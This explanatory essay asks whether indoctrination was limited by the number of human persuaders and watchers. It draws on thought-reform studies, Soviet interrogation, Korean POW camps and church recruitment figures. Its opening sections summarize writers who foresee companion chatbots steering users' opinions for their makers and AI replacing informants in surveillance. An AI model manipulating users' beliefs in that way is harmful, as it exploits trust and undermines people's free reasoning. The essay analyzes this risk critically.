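# Did indoctrination depend on large numbers of people, and could AI replace them?

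## What is the claim that indoctrination was limited by labor?

Indoctrination is a sustained effort to make people hold a doctrine while keeping them from weighing it freely against alternatives. In the twentieth century, some prisons indoctrinated inmates, some religious and political groups indoctrinated recruits, and some states reinforced indoctrination by spying on their citizens. This work took many people, including instructors, cellmates, recruiters, officers and informants. Since about 2020, several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have suggested that the need for so many people limited the spread of indoctrination, and that AI able to converse with people, befriend them and monitor them could remove that limit.

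A case from Shanghai shows how much labor it could take to indoctrinate one person. In the early 1950s, five armed men arrested Charles Vincent, a French doctor who had practiced in China for twenty years. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed him in Hong Kong shortly after his release and described the case at length in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961). Vincent's captors put him in a bare cell, eight feet by twelve, with eight Chinese prisoners. The authorities had picked them because they were further along in their own reform, and they could earn credit toward release by working on him. They sat him in the middle of the floor and shouted accusations for hours. Then an interrogator, an interpreter and a secretary took over for ten hours, until six in the morning. Some three months later, Vincent joined the cell's group study, which filled ten to sixteen hours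 of every day. He was held for three and a half years.

Around a dozen people worked on one prisoner, whereas ChatGPT holds separate conversations with more than 1 billion people each week, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). CTV News reported that the figure was 900 million in late February. The comparison is only about ratios, since OpenAI did not build ChatGPT to convert anyone to a doctrine, and asking it a few questions a week is nothing like Vincent's ordeal.

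Vincent went through thought reform, the Chinese Communist program of confession, criticism and group study for remaking a person's beliefs. Schein's *Coercive Persuasion* (1961) gives "ideological remolding" as another translation of the Chinese phrase. "Brainwashing" is better known but less useful, because writers soon stretched it to cover every Communist effort to extract confessions, along with ordinary schooling and propaganda. Vincent was held in what one can call a group cell, in which inmates further along in their reform press a newcomer to confess and change.

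### Talking, watching and holding

Vincent's captors talked to him, watched him and physically held him. These are different jobs, but the same eight men in his cell did some of each. They argued with him, wrote down what he said and did, and kept him standing in chains that the interrogator had ordered. The cell chief reported to prison officials every day and came back with instructions.

Talking covers arguing, teaching, questioning and befriending. In a Communist party, much of this work fell to cadres, trained party workers who lead, teach or supervise others. In a sect, it falls to recruiters. A handler is someone who works on a single target or informant over time. Talking is the work that AI seems able to take over most directly. A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can hold conversations and read documents. A chatbot is a language model set up for conversation,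 and a companion chatbot is one that acts as a friend, partner or confidant over weeks or months.

Watching means finding out what people say and do, and then making sense of the reports. Police officers do some of this, but informants, people outside the police who secretly or routinely report on others, do much more. Language models can read intercepted messages far faster than any officer, though they will also flag some innocent people and harmless messages as threats. Watching can be useful to a state without converting anyone. If people know that dissent brings punishment, many will publicly profess views they don't hold, which social scientists call preference falsification. Vincent at first professed the correct line without believing it, and started to accept it only over weeks and months.

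Guards and whoever puts on the chains keep the prisoner captive. A language model cannot do that without machines or people that act on its output. This matters because Lifton thought the power of thought reform came from combining coercion with an almost religious appeal to the prisoner's own enthusiasm, not from talk alone. If he was right, using a language model for the talk would replace only one of these parts, and it would still be unclear how well talk works without coercion.

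### The argument and who has made it

Put as a chain of premises, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Intensive personal influence changes beliefs more than broadcasting does.
2. Such influence takes many hours of human work for each person it changes.
3. Governments, parties and sects never had enough of those hours to reach most people.
4. AI can supply the hours cheaply.
5. So indoctrination will reach many more people than it used to.

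The labor bottleneck is the claim that the supply of human persuaders and watchers was the binding constraint on indoctrination, meaning the limit that kept it from going further, so that relaxing any other limit would have changed little. The conclusion depends on this claim, which is slightly stronger than saying that such people were scarce. A sect can be short of recruiters and still gain little from hiring more if hardly anyone is willing to listen to them.

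Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, came closest to stating the whole argument. In 2021 Barnes wrote that existing persuasion is "very bottlenecked on personalized interaction time". Barnes thought that friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than existing media do, but conceded that good data on this are hard to get. If so, AI would only have to spend a lot of time with people, as a romantic companion, tutor, assistant or therapist, and could be no more persuasive than a human. As a benchmark for "moderately competent" persuasion, Barnes imagined a companion chatbot tailored to each user. After some months, about half of the people who tried it would have formed an emotional bond with it, and it would sway their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would. Its makers would fully control the opinions it promoted.

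Barnes also argued that short contacts should not do much, because evolution ought to have made people hard to manipulate by strangers they have no reason to trust. That would explain why indoctrination is limited by hours of contact, but it also means that those hours may achieve nothing without trust. Barnes was not especially confident in the threat, and put it at perhaps a tenth the size of the more standard danger that AI developers fail to align their systems' goals with human ones. In one of the milder futures Barnes sketched, authoritarian states adopt AI tutors that are little better than their existing schools at instilling ideology, partly because nobody can easily collect data on how opinions change over years.

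Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Persuasion Tools* (2020), made a related argument that depends less on labor. His tools include software that tests and targets messages, feeds that select what people read, chatbots, and "coaches" that tell a human persuader what to say next. Much of the gain comes from programs that can learn, from records of millions of conversations, which approach works on which sort of person. No human recruiter has the time or data to do that. This raises the success rate of each contact, and with a coach, a human still does the talking. Kokotajlo expected progress to be slow, defenses to improve alongside it, and the harm to public reasoning to be real but not massive. He later said he was unsure whether chatbots would ever become a big deal.

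The historian Yuval Noah Harari has written mostly about surveillance. Harari (2020), in *the world after coronavirus*, pointed out that the KGB, the Soviet security service, could not assign an agent to each of 240 million citizens or process all the information those agents would have gathered. His 2024 book *Nexus* uses Romania as an example. Because agents have to sleep, the secret police would have needed at least 40 million of them to follow 20 million Romanians around the clock, but it had about 40,000. A daily report on each person would have produced 7.3 billion reports a year for someone to read. By Harari's estimate, an analyst who read for twelve hours a day for forty years, without a day off, would get through about 2.6 billion words, an amount that language models in 2024 could process in a couple of hours.

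More agents also meant more people to distrust. The Romanian regime spied on its own spies, so part of each increase in staff went into watching the staff. In an interview with Truex, *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Molly Roberts raised the possibility that a government could use machines instead of human watchers whose incentives differ from its own. Harari's arithmetic shows that total surveillance was out of reach, but not that control was. He says that the real power of these police forces lay in the fear that they might be watching, and fear doesn't require an agent for every citizen.

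Harari says less about talking. In an essay about chatbots, *Why we should ban AI that pretends to be human* (ISPR, 2024), he wrote that an intimate friend can sway opinions "in a way that mass media cannot", and that chatbots are gaining the ability to "mass-produce intimate relationships". These remarks cover the premises about personal influence and cheap supply, but the essay gives little evidence for them. Harari's example is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who risked and lost his job in 2022 on behalf of a chatbot he believed to be conscious. One case is weak evidence of how often such attachments form, or of whether anyone could steer them toward a doctrine.

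In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that autocracies have so far needed humans to carry out their orders, including holding and punishing people, and that humans sometimes balk.

### A simple model

It helps to write down what more labor would actually buy. Suppose an organization has H hours of persuaders' time a year and spends h hours on each person it tries to convert. It can make H/h attempts a year. If a fraction p of the attempts succeed, it gains Hp/h converts a year. If a fraction r of its adherents drop out each year, then with N adherents it loses rN. Membership settles where gains and losses are equal:

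N = Hp/(hr)

The following figures are invented, and real success and dropout rates could be far from them. Suppose 1,000 handlers each work 2,000 hours a year, so H is 2 million. If each attempt takes 200 hours (h = 200), they make 10,000 attempts a year. If 5% of attempts succeed (p = 0.05), they gain 500 converts a year, and if a quarter of members leave each year (r = 0.25), membership eventually settles at 2,000. Starting from nothing, the organization has about 1,500 members after five years and 1,900 after ten.

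Each full-time handler can maintain only two lasting adherents. Most of the effort goes into the 95% of attempts that fail, so each convert takes h/p = 4,000 hours, or two years of a handler's work. At that rate, maintaining 10 million adherents would take 5 million handlers. Better technique raises membership only in proportion to the increase in p. Kokotajlo imagined a coach that makes a persuader's requests 30% more likely to succeed, and if p rose by the same 30%, membership would grow from 2,000 to 2,600. These figures support the intuition behind the labor bottleneck, which seems right given the assumptions.

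The most questionable assumption is that H is fixed, because converts can become persuaders, as Vincent's cellmates more or less did. Suppose each adherent spends k hours a year converting others. At k = 500, membership settles at 4,000 instead of 2,000. Once k exceeds hr/p, which here is 1,000 hours a year or about 20 hours a week, the movement recruits members faster than it loses them and keeps growing until something other than labor stops it. That is a lot of time to ask of a member, but committed movements do ask for a lot. A labor bottleneck is therefore more plausible for organizations that rely on paid staff than for ones whose members recruit.

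Suppose AI multiplies H by 1,000 and the other numbers stay the same. There would be 10 million attempts and 500,000 converts a year, and eventually 2 million adherents. But AI can supply only the speaker's hours, and each hour of one-to-one persuasion also takes an hour of a listener's time. To get to 2 million adherents, 10 million people a year would each have to listen for 200 hours, a little over half an hour a day.

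To include this in the model, let L be the total number of hours that people will spend listening in a year, and replace H with the smaller of H and L. As long as H is smaller than L, labor limits membership, and extra speakers add members in proportion. Once H reaches L, extra speakers add no members. If only 100,000 people a year will give their 200 hours, membership stops at 20,000 however many chatbots the organization runs, so the thousandfold increase in labor produces a tenfold increase in members.

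L is hard to estimate. Ten million people looks attainable in that it is only 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, but those users come for their own purposes, such as filling in a tax form, and that time doesn't go to a doctrine. Jennifer Pan, a scholar of political communication who was Truex's other guest, doubts that easier production changes much here. Even if language models create enormous amounts of information, Pan said, "the constraint is still attention". The natural reply is that people would seek out Barnes's companions for company or help, and the persuasion would take place during hours they were already spending. Whether it would still work over 200 hours of mostly unrelated talk depends on h and p, and it is generous to hold both constant while H grows a thousandfold. Recruiters presumably start with the most likely prospects, so the ten-millionth person would probably be harder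 to convert than the first.

Vincent sat through up to sixteen hours of study a day because he could not leave the prison, so the prison did not have to attract listeners. The guards' labor, unlike the cellmates' arguments, went into raising L. An organization that replaces its talkers with AI and has no guards must find people willing to listen.

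## How much labor did thought reform take, and what did it achieve?

The Chinese Communists adapted their prison methods from those of the Soviet security police, but they used people very differently. A Soviet political prisoner spent most of his time alone and talked mainly to one interrogator, while a Chinese prisoner going through thought reform was almost never alone, and most of the people working on him were other prisoners. *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the State"* (Hinkle and Wolff, 1956) describes both systems in detail. Hinkle and Wolff were New York doctors who examined released prisoners, some for weeks, and got much of their information about the police from experts they did not name.

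### The Soviet method: isolation and one interrogator

A Soviet case began when an investigator, usually no more senior than a major, wrote a plan setting out why he suspected someone, what evidence he needed and how he would have the person watched. His superiors criticized and approved the plan. An officer and several other men usually made the arrest, and then a second officer took over the case. He also submitted a plan, covering the crimes he expected to find, the motives behind them and how he would act toward that particular prisoner. In some prisons he reviewed the plan with his superiors after every interrogation.

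With an important or defiant prisoner, the interrogator might then wait for weeks. The prisoner sat in a small cell with nothing to read and nobody to talk to, while a guard checked through a peephole that he kept to the rules. Hinkle and Wolff thought that four to six weeks of this usually left a first-time prisoner docile and dejected. It also left him so eager for company that he might look forward to interrogation and try to prolong it. This took very little labor, since one guard could presumably watch a whole corridor.

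The sessions took place at night, usually with a single officer, who often wrote his own notes. The first few covered the prisoner's entire life, which filled out the file and gave the officer contradictions to pursue. He then demanded more, turned hostile, and applied pressure such as sleep deprivation or long hours of standing. When he judged the prisoner close to collapse, he suddenly became friendly. He offered tea and cigarettes, said he regretted the prison regulations, and suggested that the confession was a formality. A prisoner who cooperated got several days of rest, but the pressure resumed when he had nothing new to offer. They repeated this cycle and rewrote the deposition until it contained everything the officer wanted. The officer's superiors expected him to settle the case within six weeks to three months of the arrest.

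Hinkle and Wolff do not give the usual length of a session, so any total is a guess. If an officer spent five hours a night with a prisoner for forty nights, the total would be 200 hours, the same figure assumed in the model above for one attempt at conversion. Surveillance, arrest and guarding would add more hours.

Even this much labor was hard to find. According to tradition, the early Soviet police began interrogating at night because their other duties filled the day. In the 1950s, most KGB officers preferred espionage or paramilitary work. Too few applied to become interrogators, so district chiefs met their quotas by assigning men, often the ones they valued least. An unimportant prisoner therefore tended to get an interrogator of average ability and little enthusiasm, while the KGB kept its skilled interrogators for important cases.

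All this work produced a signed deposition. The KGB took little interest in what prisoners would believe later, provided they behaved through the trial and sentencing. The Soviet figures therefore measure the labor needed to get a confession, and they are little evidence of how much it took to change someone's beliefs. Some prisoners, however, came to regard the interrogator as the only sympathetic person in their world, and a few signed largely because they feared he would be punished if they did not.

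### The Chinese method: a cell full of prisoners

Chinese officials wanted a change in prisoners that would last after their release, and they treated the first confession as only a beginning. Some prisoners made that confession after isolation and nightly questioning much like the Soviet kind. Others went straight into a group cell, and officers interrogated them while they lived there. Chinese interrogators sometimes worked in twos or threes, with one in charge, but they more often had the prisoner write out his life story, which must have saved them some time.

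A group cell usually held about eight prisoners besides the newcomer, as Vincent's did, with barely enough room for them all to lie down. They spent the morning and afternoon in lectures and discussions, then continued with discussion and self-criticism until bedtime. The formal lectures alone could fill 56 hours a week. Either a member of the prison staff or a prisoner who was further along might give them. In the discussions that followed, every member of the cell had to reach exactly the same understanding of each point. If someone kept quiet, the others noticed and insisted on hearing an opinion. They also attacked anyone who offered platitudes or repeated the lecturer's words without conviction.

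The cell also took over part of the interrogator's job. Jailers told the cell leader how a prisoner's questioning was going. If the prisoner came back without satisfying the interrogator, he faced the same kind of shouting from his cellmates that Vincent had endured, which prisoners called "struggle." Once he made an acceptable confession, the jailers told the cell and his cellmates became milder. A short briefing from an official could therefore lead eight people to pressure a prisoner for many hours. Schein, in *Brainwashing* (1960), adds that each such cell had a leader who reported to the authorities, as Vincent's did. Schein was a psychologist who had interviewed American prisoners of war on their return from Korea and later studied civilians released from Chinese prisons.

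The cellmates had strong reasons to put in the effort. Officials told prisoners that nobody's case could be settled until he had thoroughly reformed, and breaking down another man's defenses was one accepted way to prove he had. Some cellmates had come to believe what they were teaching. Others felt sorry for the newcomer and thought he would survive only by giving in. Prisoners were also far more violent toward each other than the guards were toward them, so officials could mostly follow their own rule against beatings even as prisoners beat each other.

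In an appendix to *Coercive Persuasion*, Schein's collaborator Curtis Barker sorted the people who worked on a prisoner into eight types: the arresting officer, guard, interrogator, indoctrinator, administrator, interpreter, cellmate and judge. Barker thought none of them could have brought about the change alone, but considered the cellmate the most important. In most known cases a prisoner had five to eight of them.

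Schein gives several reasons why a group might achieve things that one tireless persuader could not. Whatever evasion a prisoner tried, at least one cellmate was likely to recognize it. At least one was also likely to resemble him enough in background or temperament for him to identify with that person. Several people who seemed to have reached the same view independently were harder to dismiss than one. And once he began to change, he had models to copy and people who could tell him at once whether he was getting it right. If this is correct, eight people for one hour were worth more than one person for eight hours, and a simple count of hours understates what the cell contributed. (Whether software could play the part of convincing peers is a separate question.)

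For a rough estimate, suppose nine prisoners study for ten hours a day over a year, which is the low end of what Vincent described. Each of them gets 3,650 hours of study, and a newcomer's eight cellmates spend about 29,000 hours in the room with him. Not all of those hours should count as labor spent on him, because the eight were going through their own reform at the same time. But almost none of them were official labor. If a staff instructor gave the full 56 hours of lectures each week to this one cell, that would take about 320 staff hours per prisoner per year. If an advanced prisoner lectured instead, and an official only spent half an hour a day with the cell leader, it would take about 20. Interrogation and guarding would add to both figures. Officials' time may therefore have been a few percent of the total, or less.

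This only worked in a prison that already had reformed prisoners to put in the cells, and it took years. The Westerners in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* spent between one and five years in prison. That isn't a measure of how long conversion took, because the Chinese often released foreigners for diplomatic or propaganda reasons, and Hinkle and Wolff found no direct relation between a prisoner's time in the cell and his progress. One man in *Coercive Persuasion* resisted for two years, making concessions in his behavior but feeling no guilt, before a personal crisis led him to accept his captors' judgment of him. Some prisoners who wanted to embrace Communism still fought particular demands until they were exhausted.

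### Results among Western prisoners

The Chinese arrested several hundred European and American civilians, but Schein estimated that perhaps no more than 50 went through the full process. The rest were in inefficient prisons, or their captors did not think them important enough to reform. Many never shared a cell with prisoners more advanced in their reform. They sat in solitary confinement or with other "reactionaries" they were forbidden to speak to, or they went through study and criticism as a daily ritual that nobody took very seriously.

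Almost all the successes came from one prison in Peking, and Schein attributed this at least partly to its staff being more skilled and motivated than those elsewhere. This is consistent with good persuaders being scarce, but it doesn't show whether the other prisons would have produced many converts with similar staff.

Even prisoners who got the full treatment rarely came out as convinced Communists. Schein thought conversion required both an effective group cell and some predisposition in the prisoner. Hinkle and Wolff's description of the "successfully brain-washed" suggests that the predisposition was considerable. These people had rebelled against their parents' way of life long before their arrest, had few ties to their home countries, and all spoke fluent Chinese. Most had sympathized with socialist ideas for years and had turned down the chance to leave China after the revolution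 because they wanted to see how it would turn out. Years of intense pressure moved them from sympathy to commitment, which is a much smaller change than the popular picture of brainwashing implies.

Most did not stay committed. Hinkle and Wolff report that these prisoners were openly pro-Communist for up to several months after release, and that most then went back to sympathizing with some of the ideas while living conventional middle-class lives. Former prisoners in general talked to friends, read back issues of magazines, and compared what they found with what they had learned in the cell. *Coercive Persuasion* describes a similar group, who repeated Communist stock phrases on arrival in Hong Kong and began to reconsider a few weeks to a year later. A very small number changed more deeply. Some of these alternated between seeing prison as a benefit and seeing it as a horror, while others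 made the new values a lasting part of how they saw themselves.

The earlier model's dropout rate, r, was very high once people left China. It may have been much lower for Chinese converts, who went home to neighbors, newspapers and meetings that supported what they had learned. Schein expected the permanence of any change to depend on whether it fitted the person's other values and whether people at home supported it. If so, the labor continued after conversion, because someone had to keep up that support.

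All of this evidence comes from very few people. Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese, and Schein's group interviewed 15 Americans. Schein's group deliberately picked people who had felt the full force of thought reform and had either changed or held out, so their sample can't show how often it succeeded. The sample also included no prisoners still in China. The timing of the interviews matters too. Lifton met Vincent five days after he crossed the border, when the prison was still vivid and his views were still confused. Schein's interviews took place some three to five years after the experience, and by then a former prisoner living in 1950s America had good reason to play down what he had once believed.

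The sponsorship of this research is another reason for caution. Hinkle and Wolff were consultants to the US Defense Department when they assembled their material. The Asia Foundation paid for the first seven months of Lifton's research, and Schein thanked an official of the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology for consistent support. The CIA secretly funded both organizations. Yet Hinkle, Wolff, Lifton and Schein all rejected the popular belief that the Communists had an irresistible technique, so they seem unlikely to have exaggerated thought reform's success to please anyone. The greater risk is perhaps that they understated it to reassure people, particularly about its effect on American soldiers.

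### The prisoner-of-war camps in Korea

In Korea the Chinese tried a less intensive version of thought reform on several thousand United Nations prisoners of war. The men attended compulsory daily lectures, followed by group discussions that cadres or cooperative prisoners monitored. These groups lacked a majority of members who had already changed, the feature that mattered most in the Peking prison. When the Chinese tried to introduce mutual criticism, the prisoners made a mockery of it.

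The persuaders were also of poor quality. One lecturer, for example, told the American prisoners that very few of them owned cars. Hinkle and Wolff considered the program badly organized compared with China's indoctrination of its own citizens, with much thinner files on individual prisoners.

Schein found virtually no ideological conversion and called the indoctrination program a dramatic failure. The camps did produce a good deal of collaboration, such as signing peace petitions, making broadcasts and writing for the camp newspaper. Estimates of how many Americans collaborated ran from 10% to 70%, depending on what counted as collaboration, and Schein thought the figures meant little. Most of the men who cooperated were trying to survive, or did not realize how the Chinese would use what they had signed. More than 40% of the prisoners had died within the first six months of captivity, mostly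 before the permanent camps were set up.

Of 7,140 Americans taken prisoner in the war, 4,418 came home and 21 refused to, or about one survivor in 200. Even this probably overstates the number of converts. According to Hinkle and Wolff, few of the 21 had any real interest in Communism. Their fellow prisoners regarded most of them as informers and collaborators, and the men who stayed feared charges in the United States.

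The camps were much better at control than at persuasion, and control took surprisingly few people. The Chinese separated officers and sergeants from the other men, put low-ranking or cooperative prisoners in charge of the squads, and removed anyone who began to emerge as a leader. They also recruited informers and let the men know they had heard about private conversations. Prisoners stopped trusting one another and withdrew into themselves. Schein says this distrust, the isolation of the camps, and the difficulty of passing unnoticed among Koreans allowed a minimum of guards to run the camps. But the distrust also broke up the groups through which persuasion might have worked, since men who confide in nobody are probably hard to convert by discussion.

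Concentrating more effort on fewer men produced confessions, but not reliably. The Chinese put 78 captured airmen through criminal-style interrogation, often with extreme brutality, to make them admit to germ warfare. Thirty-eight confessed and 40 did not. The amount of physical pressure did not seem to predict who would confess. Hinkle and Wolff attributed much of the resistance to the airmen knowing that the charge was false and that no reinterpretation of their conduct could make it true. By contrast, a civilian who had described economic conditions in a letter home could eventually agree that this was espionage by the Communist definition.

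The Soviet Union had done somewhat better with German prisoners in the Second World War. Hinkle and Wolff cite an estimate that about 10% of them developed sympathy for Communism. They were not very impressed, because Germany had had a large Communist party before Hitler and many of these soldiers may have been sympathetic to begin with.

### Extending it to a whole country

The party aimed thought reform mainly at the Chinese population, for which it had many practiced persuaders, an advantage it lacked with foreigners. Schein traces this to the civil war. Communist guerrilla units were small, scattered and dependent on peasants for food, so ordinary soldiers had to know the doctrine well enough to win over a village. The party also recruited by converting captured enemy troops. After 1949 it trained more cadres in "revolutionary universities," where students went through several months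 of confession and group discussion, and in schools with a one-year course. This makes the party a fairly good example of the self-recruiting movement in the earlier model.

The basic unit of thought reform was the study group. According to Schein, groups averaging 10 to 12 people met in every village, school, factory, jail and farm, usually under a cadre who reported to higher authorities on how the members were doing. Members discussed a reading or lecture and worked out how it applied to each person's life. They were supposed to raise any doubts about the official position, and the rest of the group then had to argue them out of those doubts. Each person also wrote a detailed autobiography for the group to criticize, and those who could not write dictated theirs to a scribe.

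The China specialist A. Doak Barnett, whom Schein quotes, reported the party's claim that in special campaigns it could mobilize 15% of the population to propagandize the other 85%. *Coercive Persuasion* puts the population at 630 million, so this would mean almost 95 million propagandists, or one for every five or six listeners. The figure describes peak effort, and the party had reason to exaggerate it. But Barker gives a similar figure for ordinary times in the book's appendix on group discussion, where propagandists make up about 10% of the average production unit, within a range of 6% to 13%. Meetings took one to four hours every day, including Sundays.

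Outside prison, a leader who takes ten people through a two-hour meeting every day spends 12 minutes a day on each of them, or 73 hours a year. With one-hour meetings it would be about 37 hours, and with four-hour meetings 146. This is surprisingly close to the time officials needed to spend on each prisoner in a group cell, though each listener got only 365 to 1,460 hours of meetings a year, while a prisoner got several thousand hours. Across the country this added up to an enormous amount of work, but most of the people who did it presumably also had ordinary jobs in the same factory or village.

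In practice many of the meetings must have been larger and less personal. Barker cites an official report on two weeks of campaigning in the city of Peng Chi, where senior cadres gave 625 talks to a total audience of 70,000, and 25,000 people took part in 270 group discussions. That is an average of 112 people per talk and 93 per discussion, too many to examine each person's thoughts in an evening. The cadres then arranged interviews with every family in the city, which suggests they did not think the meetings were enough.

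People came because staying away was dangerous. The party told its propagandists to persuade and not to coerce, but everyone knew about the labor camps and the executions. Hinkle and Wolff concluded that the program had produced "superficial conformity and acquiescence" in the population at large. Schein was less sure. Visitors to China were struck by how alike everyone spoke and acted, and Schein had little doubt that the idealism of the message appealed to many young people. But when Mao invited criticism in the Hundred Flowers campaign, a burst of it followed. Defectors reported that people only went through the motions in their study groups, and released Westerners had met many unrepentant critics in the prisons. Schein concluded that the effects were uneven and depended on the skill of the local cadres.

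It is hard to conclude much more than that, because a visitor can't tell sincere belief from preference falsification. Lifton's 15 Chinese interviewees could speak more freely in Hong Kong, but they were intellectuals, and many had left the mainland because they had reacted badly to thought reform. People on whom it had worked had less reason to leave. Schein thought it possible that the Chinese had won the general population over to their ideology far more successfully than other totalitarian governments had, and he recommended that students of China keep watching.

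## How much labor does it take to recruit one convert?

A church or sect that recruits from the general public cannot force people to stay, so much of its effort goes into people who leave. Its labor is easier to measure than a prison's because one can count how many people started and how many stayed. Some of the best counts come from the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in Korea in 1954, and others from two much larger churches that publish their own statistics.

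### The Unification Church's workshops

The church's best-known recruiting operation in the 1970s was in northern California. Members struck up conversations with young people on the street or near a campus and invited them to dinner at a communal house. Each guest had one member as a host, who sat beside them and asked about their life. After dinner, guests heard a talk about ideals and community and were invited to spend a weekend in the country. Recruiters around San Francisco often did not say which church they belonged to. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter, who studied the movement, gathered from members in different parts of the country that about half of the recruits in the early 1970s had come in through some deception.

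The weekend consisted of lectures, songs, games, shared meals and small discussion groups that mixed guests with members. Each host stayed close to their guest throughout. Members discouraged talk that strayed from the day's themes and praised guests lavishly. According to a review in The Spectator (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker received a rose in San Francisco as "beautiful person of the weekend." When the weekend ended, hosts urged their guests to stay for a week, and then for a longer course that brought the total to about three weeks.

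Eileen Barker (not the Barker who worked with Schein) did the most thorough study of how well this worked. The church had approached her. In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* (2011), she says it took about two years to get access on her own terms, including independent funding and a complete list of British members. She interviewed a random sample of members, usually for eight hours or more, and lived in the church's centers for days or weeks at a time. British Religion in Numbers, a catalog of surveys, lists questionnaires from 224 members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend them.

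Barker's main count covered about 1,000 people who went to an overnight program in 1979. About 90% had nothing more to do with the movement. Around 8% to 10% joined for more than a week, and about 4% were full-time members two years later. A summary of her book quoted in Wikipedia's *The Making of a Moonie* puts the share who joined for more than a week at just under 25%, but its figure for those who stayed is similar, at 5% after one year. According to the same summary, fewer than 1 in 200 of those who visited a center at least once were in the movement two years later.

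Galanter's results in the United States were close to these. He gave questionnaires to 104 guests at the start of a workshop sequence. About 70% left after the first two days, and another 20% or so left during the following weeks. Nine people joined, and six were still members a few months later. Three or four more or fewer recruits would have changed the rate a lot, but two researchers in different countries both found that roughly a tenth joined, which makes the figure more credible.

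If every guest had a host for 14 waking hours a day, a weekend took 28 hours of a member's time. At Barker's 4%, the church needed 25 guests for each one who was still a member two years later, or 700 hours of hosting. If a tenth of the guests stayed for another 19 days with a host, that adds about 670 hours. At 1 in 200, each lasting member also represents at least 200 earlier visitors to a center, and three hours with each would add 600 more. The total is roughly 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work, without counting lecturers, cooks or time spent on the street. The invented example in the model above was fairly close, with a 5% success rate and 4,000 hours per convert.

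Many sociologists took the 4% to show that the workshops were rather weak, since nearly everyone resisted them. Some critics of the movement thought it was remarkably high. They pointed out that about 1% of the people at Billy Graham's evangelical rallies came forward, and that those people then went home to their jobs and families, whereas the Unification Church got full-time missionaries. The critics have a point about the size of the commitment, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because someone who agrees to spend a weekend with strangers has already shown more interest than someone in a stadium crowd.

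### Why friends matter so much

The Unification Church recruited very differently when it first came to the United States. John Lofland and Rodney Stark, then graduate students, watched it closely from early 1962 to mid-1963, when it had 21 converts. They changed all the names in their 1965 paper, *Becoming a World-Saver*, but Stark later identified the group in *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History*.

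A missionary called Miss Lee arrived in 1959 and won five fully committed converts in two years, or one for about every 800 hours of work if she did it full time. Her public talks produced no converts, according to the sociologist Sean Everton's *Why Do Some Churches (and Synagogues, Temples, Mosques) Grow?* (2013). She first won over one of three housewives who were friends and neighbors. The other two followed, then the husband of one of them, then a man he worked with.

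Lofland and Stark proposed seven conditions for conversion. The person has felt serious frustration for a long time, tends to see problems in religious terms, and has started searching for a new religion. They meet the group at a turning point, such as a failed business or the end of college. They form a bond with at least one member and have no outside ties strong enough to pull them back. These six conditions are enough for someone to profess the belief sincerely. To devote their life to the movement, they also need daily or even hourly contact with people who have already done so.

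Converts usually grew attached to a member before they believed the doctrine. Several became devoted to Miss Lee or another member while they still found the doctrine hard to accept, and Lofland and Stark summed up conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends." People outside the group could have just as much influence. One newly married student left the movement in tears because of his wife, though he still thought its message was probably true and didn't stop believing it until months later.

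The last step, from agreement to full commitment, could take a lot of work. Miss Lee's first converts agreed with her for many months without doing much about it. They became fully committed only after she moved into a house with some of them, next door to the other two. In another case, members pressed a woman for 11 months before she gave up her apartment and moved in with them. Within two months she was completely dedicated, and she later went to Germany as a missionary.

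Lofland and Stark had full information on only 15 converts, and they built their model from the same cases they then said it fitted. Lofland later said the model was never meant for wider application, as Breschel notes in an encyclopedia entry. Still, the findings from Galanter's workshops are consistent with the model on outside ties. *How Religious Cults and Terrorist Groups Attract Members* (2015), a blog post that draws on a book by the psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko, reports that weak attachments outside the Unification Church predicted who finally joined.

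In 1980, Stark and another sociologist, William Bainbridge, used a much larger set of records: the results for all missionaries of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (the LDS or Mormon church) in Washington State in 1976–77. When missionaries knocked on strangers' doors, 0.1% of contacts led to a conversion. When a member had given them the person's name, 7% or 8% did. When they met the person in the home of an LDS friend or relative, about 50% did.

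The 500-fold difference doesn't measure how much a friend helps, because someone who agrees to meet missionaries in a friend's living room is usually well on the way to converting already. Stark (1998) notes in *The Basis of Mormon Success* that missionaries often come in after friends have brought a person to serious interest. The percentages also compare contacts of very different lengths. If a pair of missionaries spend five minutes at each door, 1,000 doors take about 170 hours of their combined time, plus any teaching that follows. That is tedious but feasible. The living-room meeting takes one evening, but it follows a friendship that took years to form, and nobody recorded those hours.

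An article in the church's magazine told members to build close friendships with outsiders and to leave religion out of the conversation at first. Another, *What Are Nonmembers Interested In?* (1977), reported that personal contact with members, not counting missionaries, reached more eventual converts than any other effort.

Recruiting through friendship takes little labor only while members still have friends to recruit. A group that picks up lonely people gains members who know few others to bring in, so it has to keep recruiting strangers, and Stark expected such groups to grow very slowly. The Hare Krishnas, who asked converts to cut their outside ties, had to recruit in public places and stayed small. However, *Cracks in the Network Conversion Paradigm* (2012) uses data from several new religions to argue that people don't always join mainly through existing social networks, and that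 the main route can change as a movement develops.

### Hours per baptism and converts per missionary

Two churches have published enough figures to estimate their labor per new member. Including them here does not imply that either is a cult.

Jehovah's Witnesses expect ordinary members to preach, and for many years they added up the hours. Their *2023 Grand Totals* list 1,791,490,713 hours of preaching and 269,517 baptisms. That is about 6,650 hours per baptism, or more than three years of full-time work. An average of 8.6 million people preached each month, for about four hours a week each, which makes 32 preachers for every baptism. Witnesses also held 7.3 million Bible studies in an average month, 27 for each person baptized that year. Most people who study are therefore not baptized within a year, and many presumably never are.

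The number of preaching hours per baptism varies considerably. It was about 6,870 in the *2019 Grand Totals* and about 10,300 in the *2022 Grand Totals*, when the pandemic had disrupted both preaching and baptisms. Fortune (2023) reported a change in how Witnesses record their preaching, and the *2024 Grand Totals* no longer include hours.

The hours in these totals exclude congregation meetings, which instruct new members and help keep existing ones. Someone baptized in 2023 may also have first met a Witness years earlier, so some of the hours spent on them may not be in that year's total. Many of those baptized are Witnesses' own children, and parents can count some of the time they spend studying with them, according to WordDisk's *Jehovah's Witnesses by country*.

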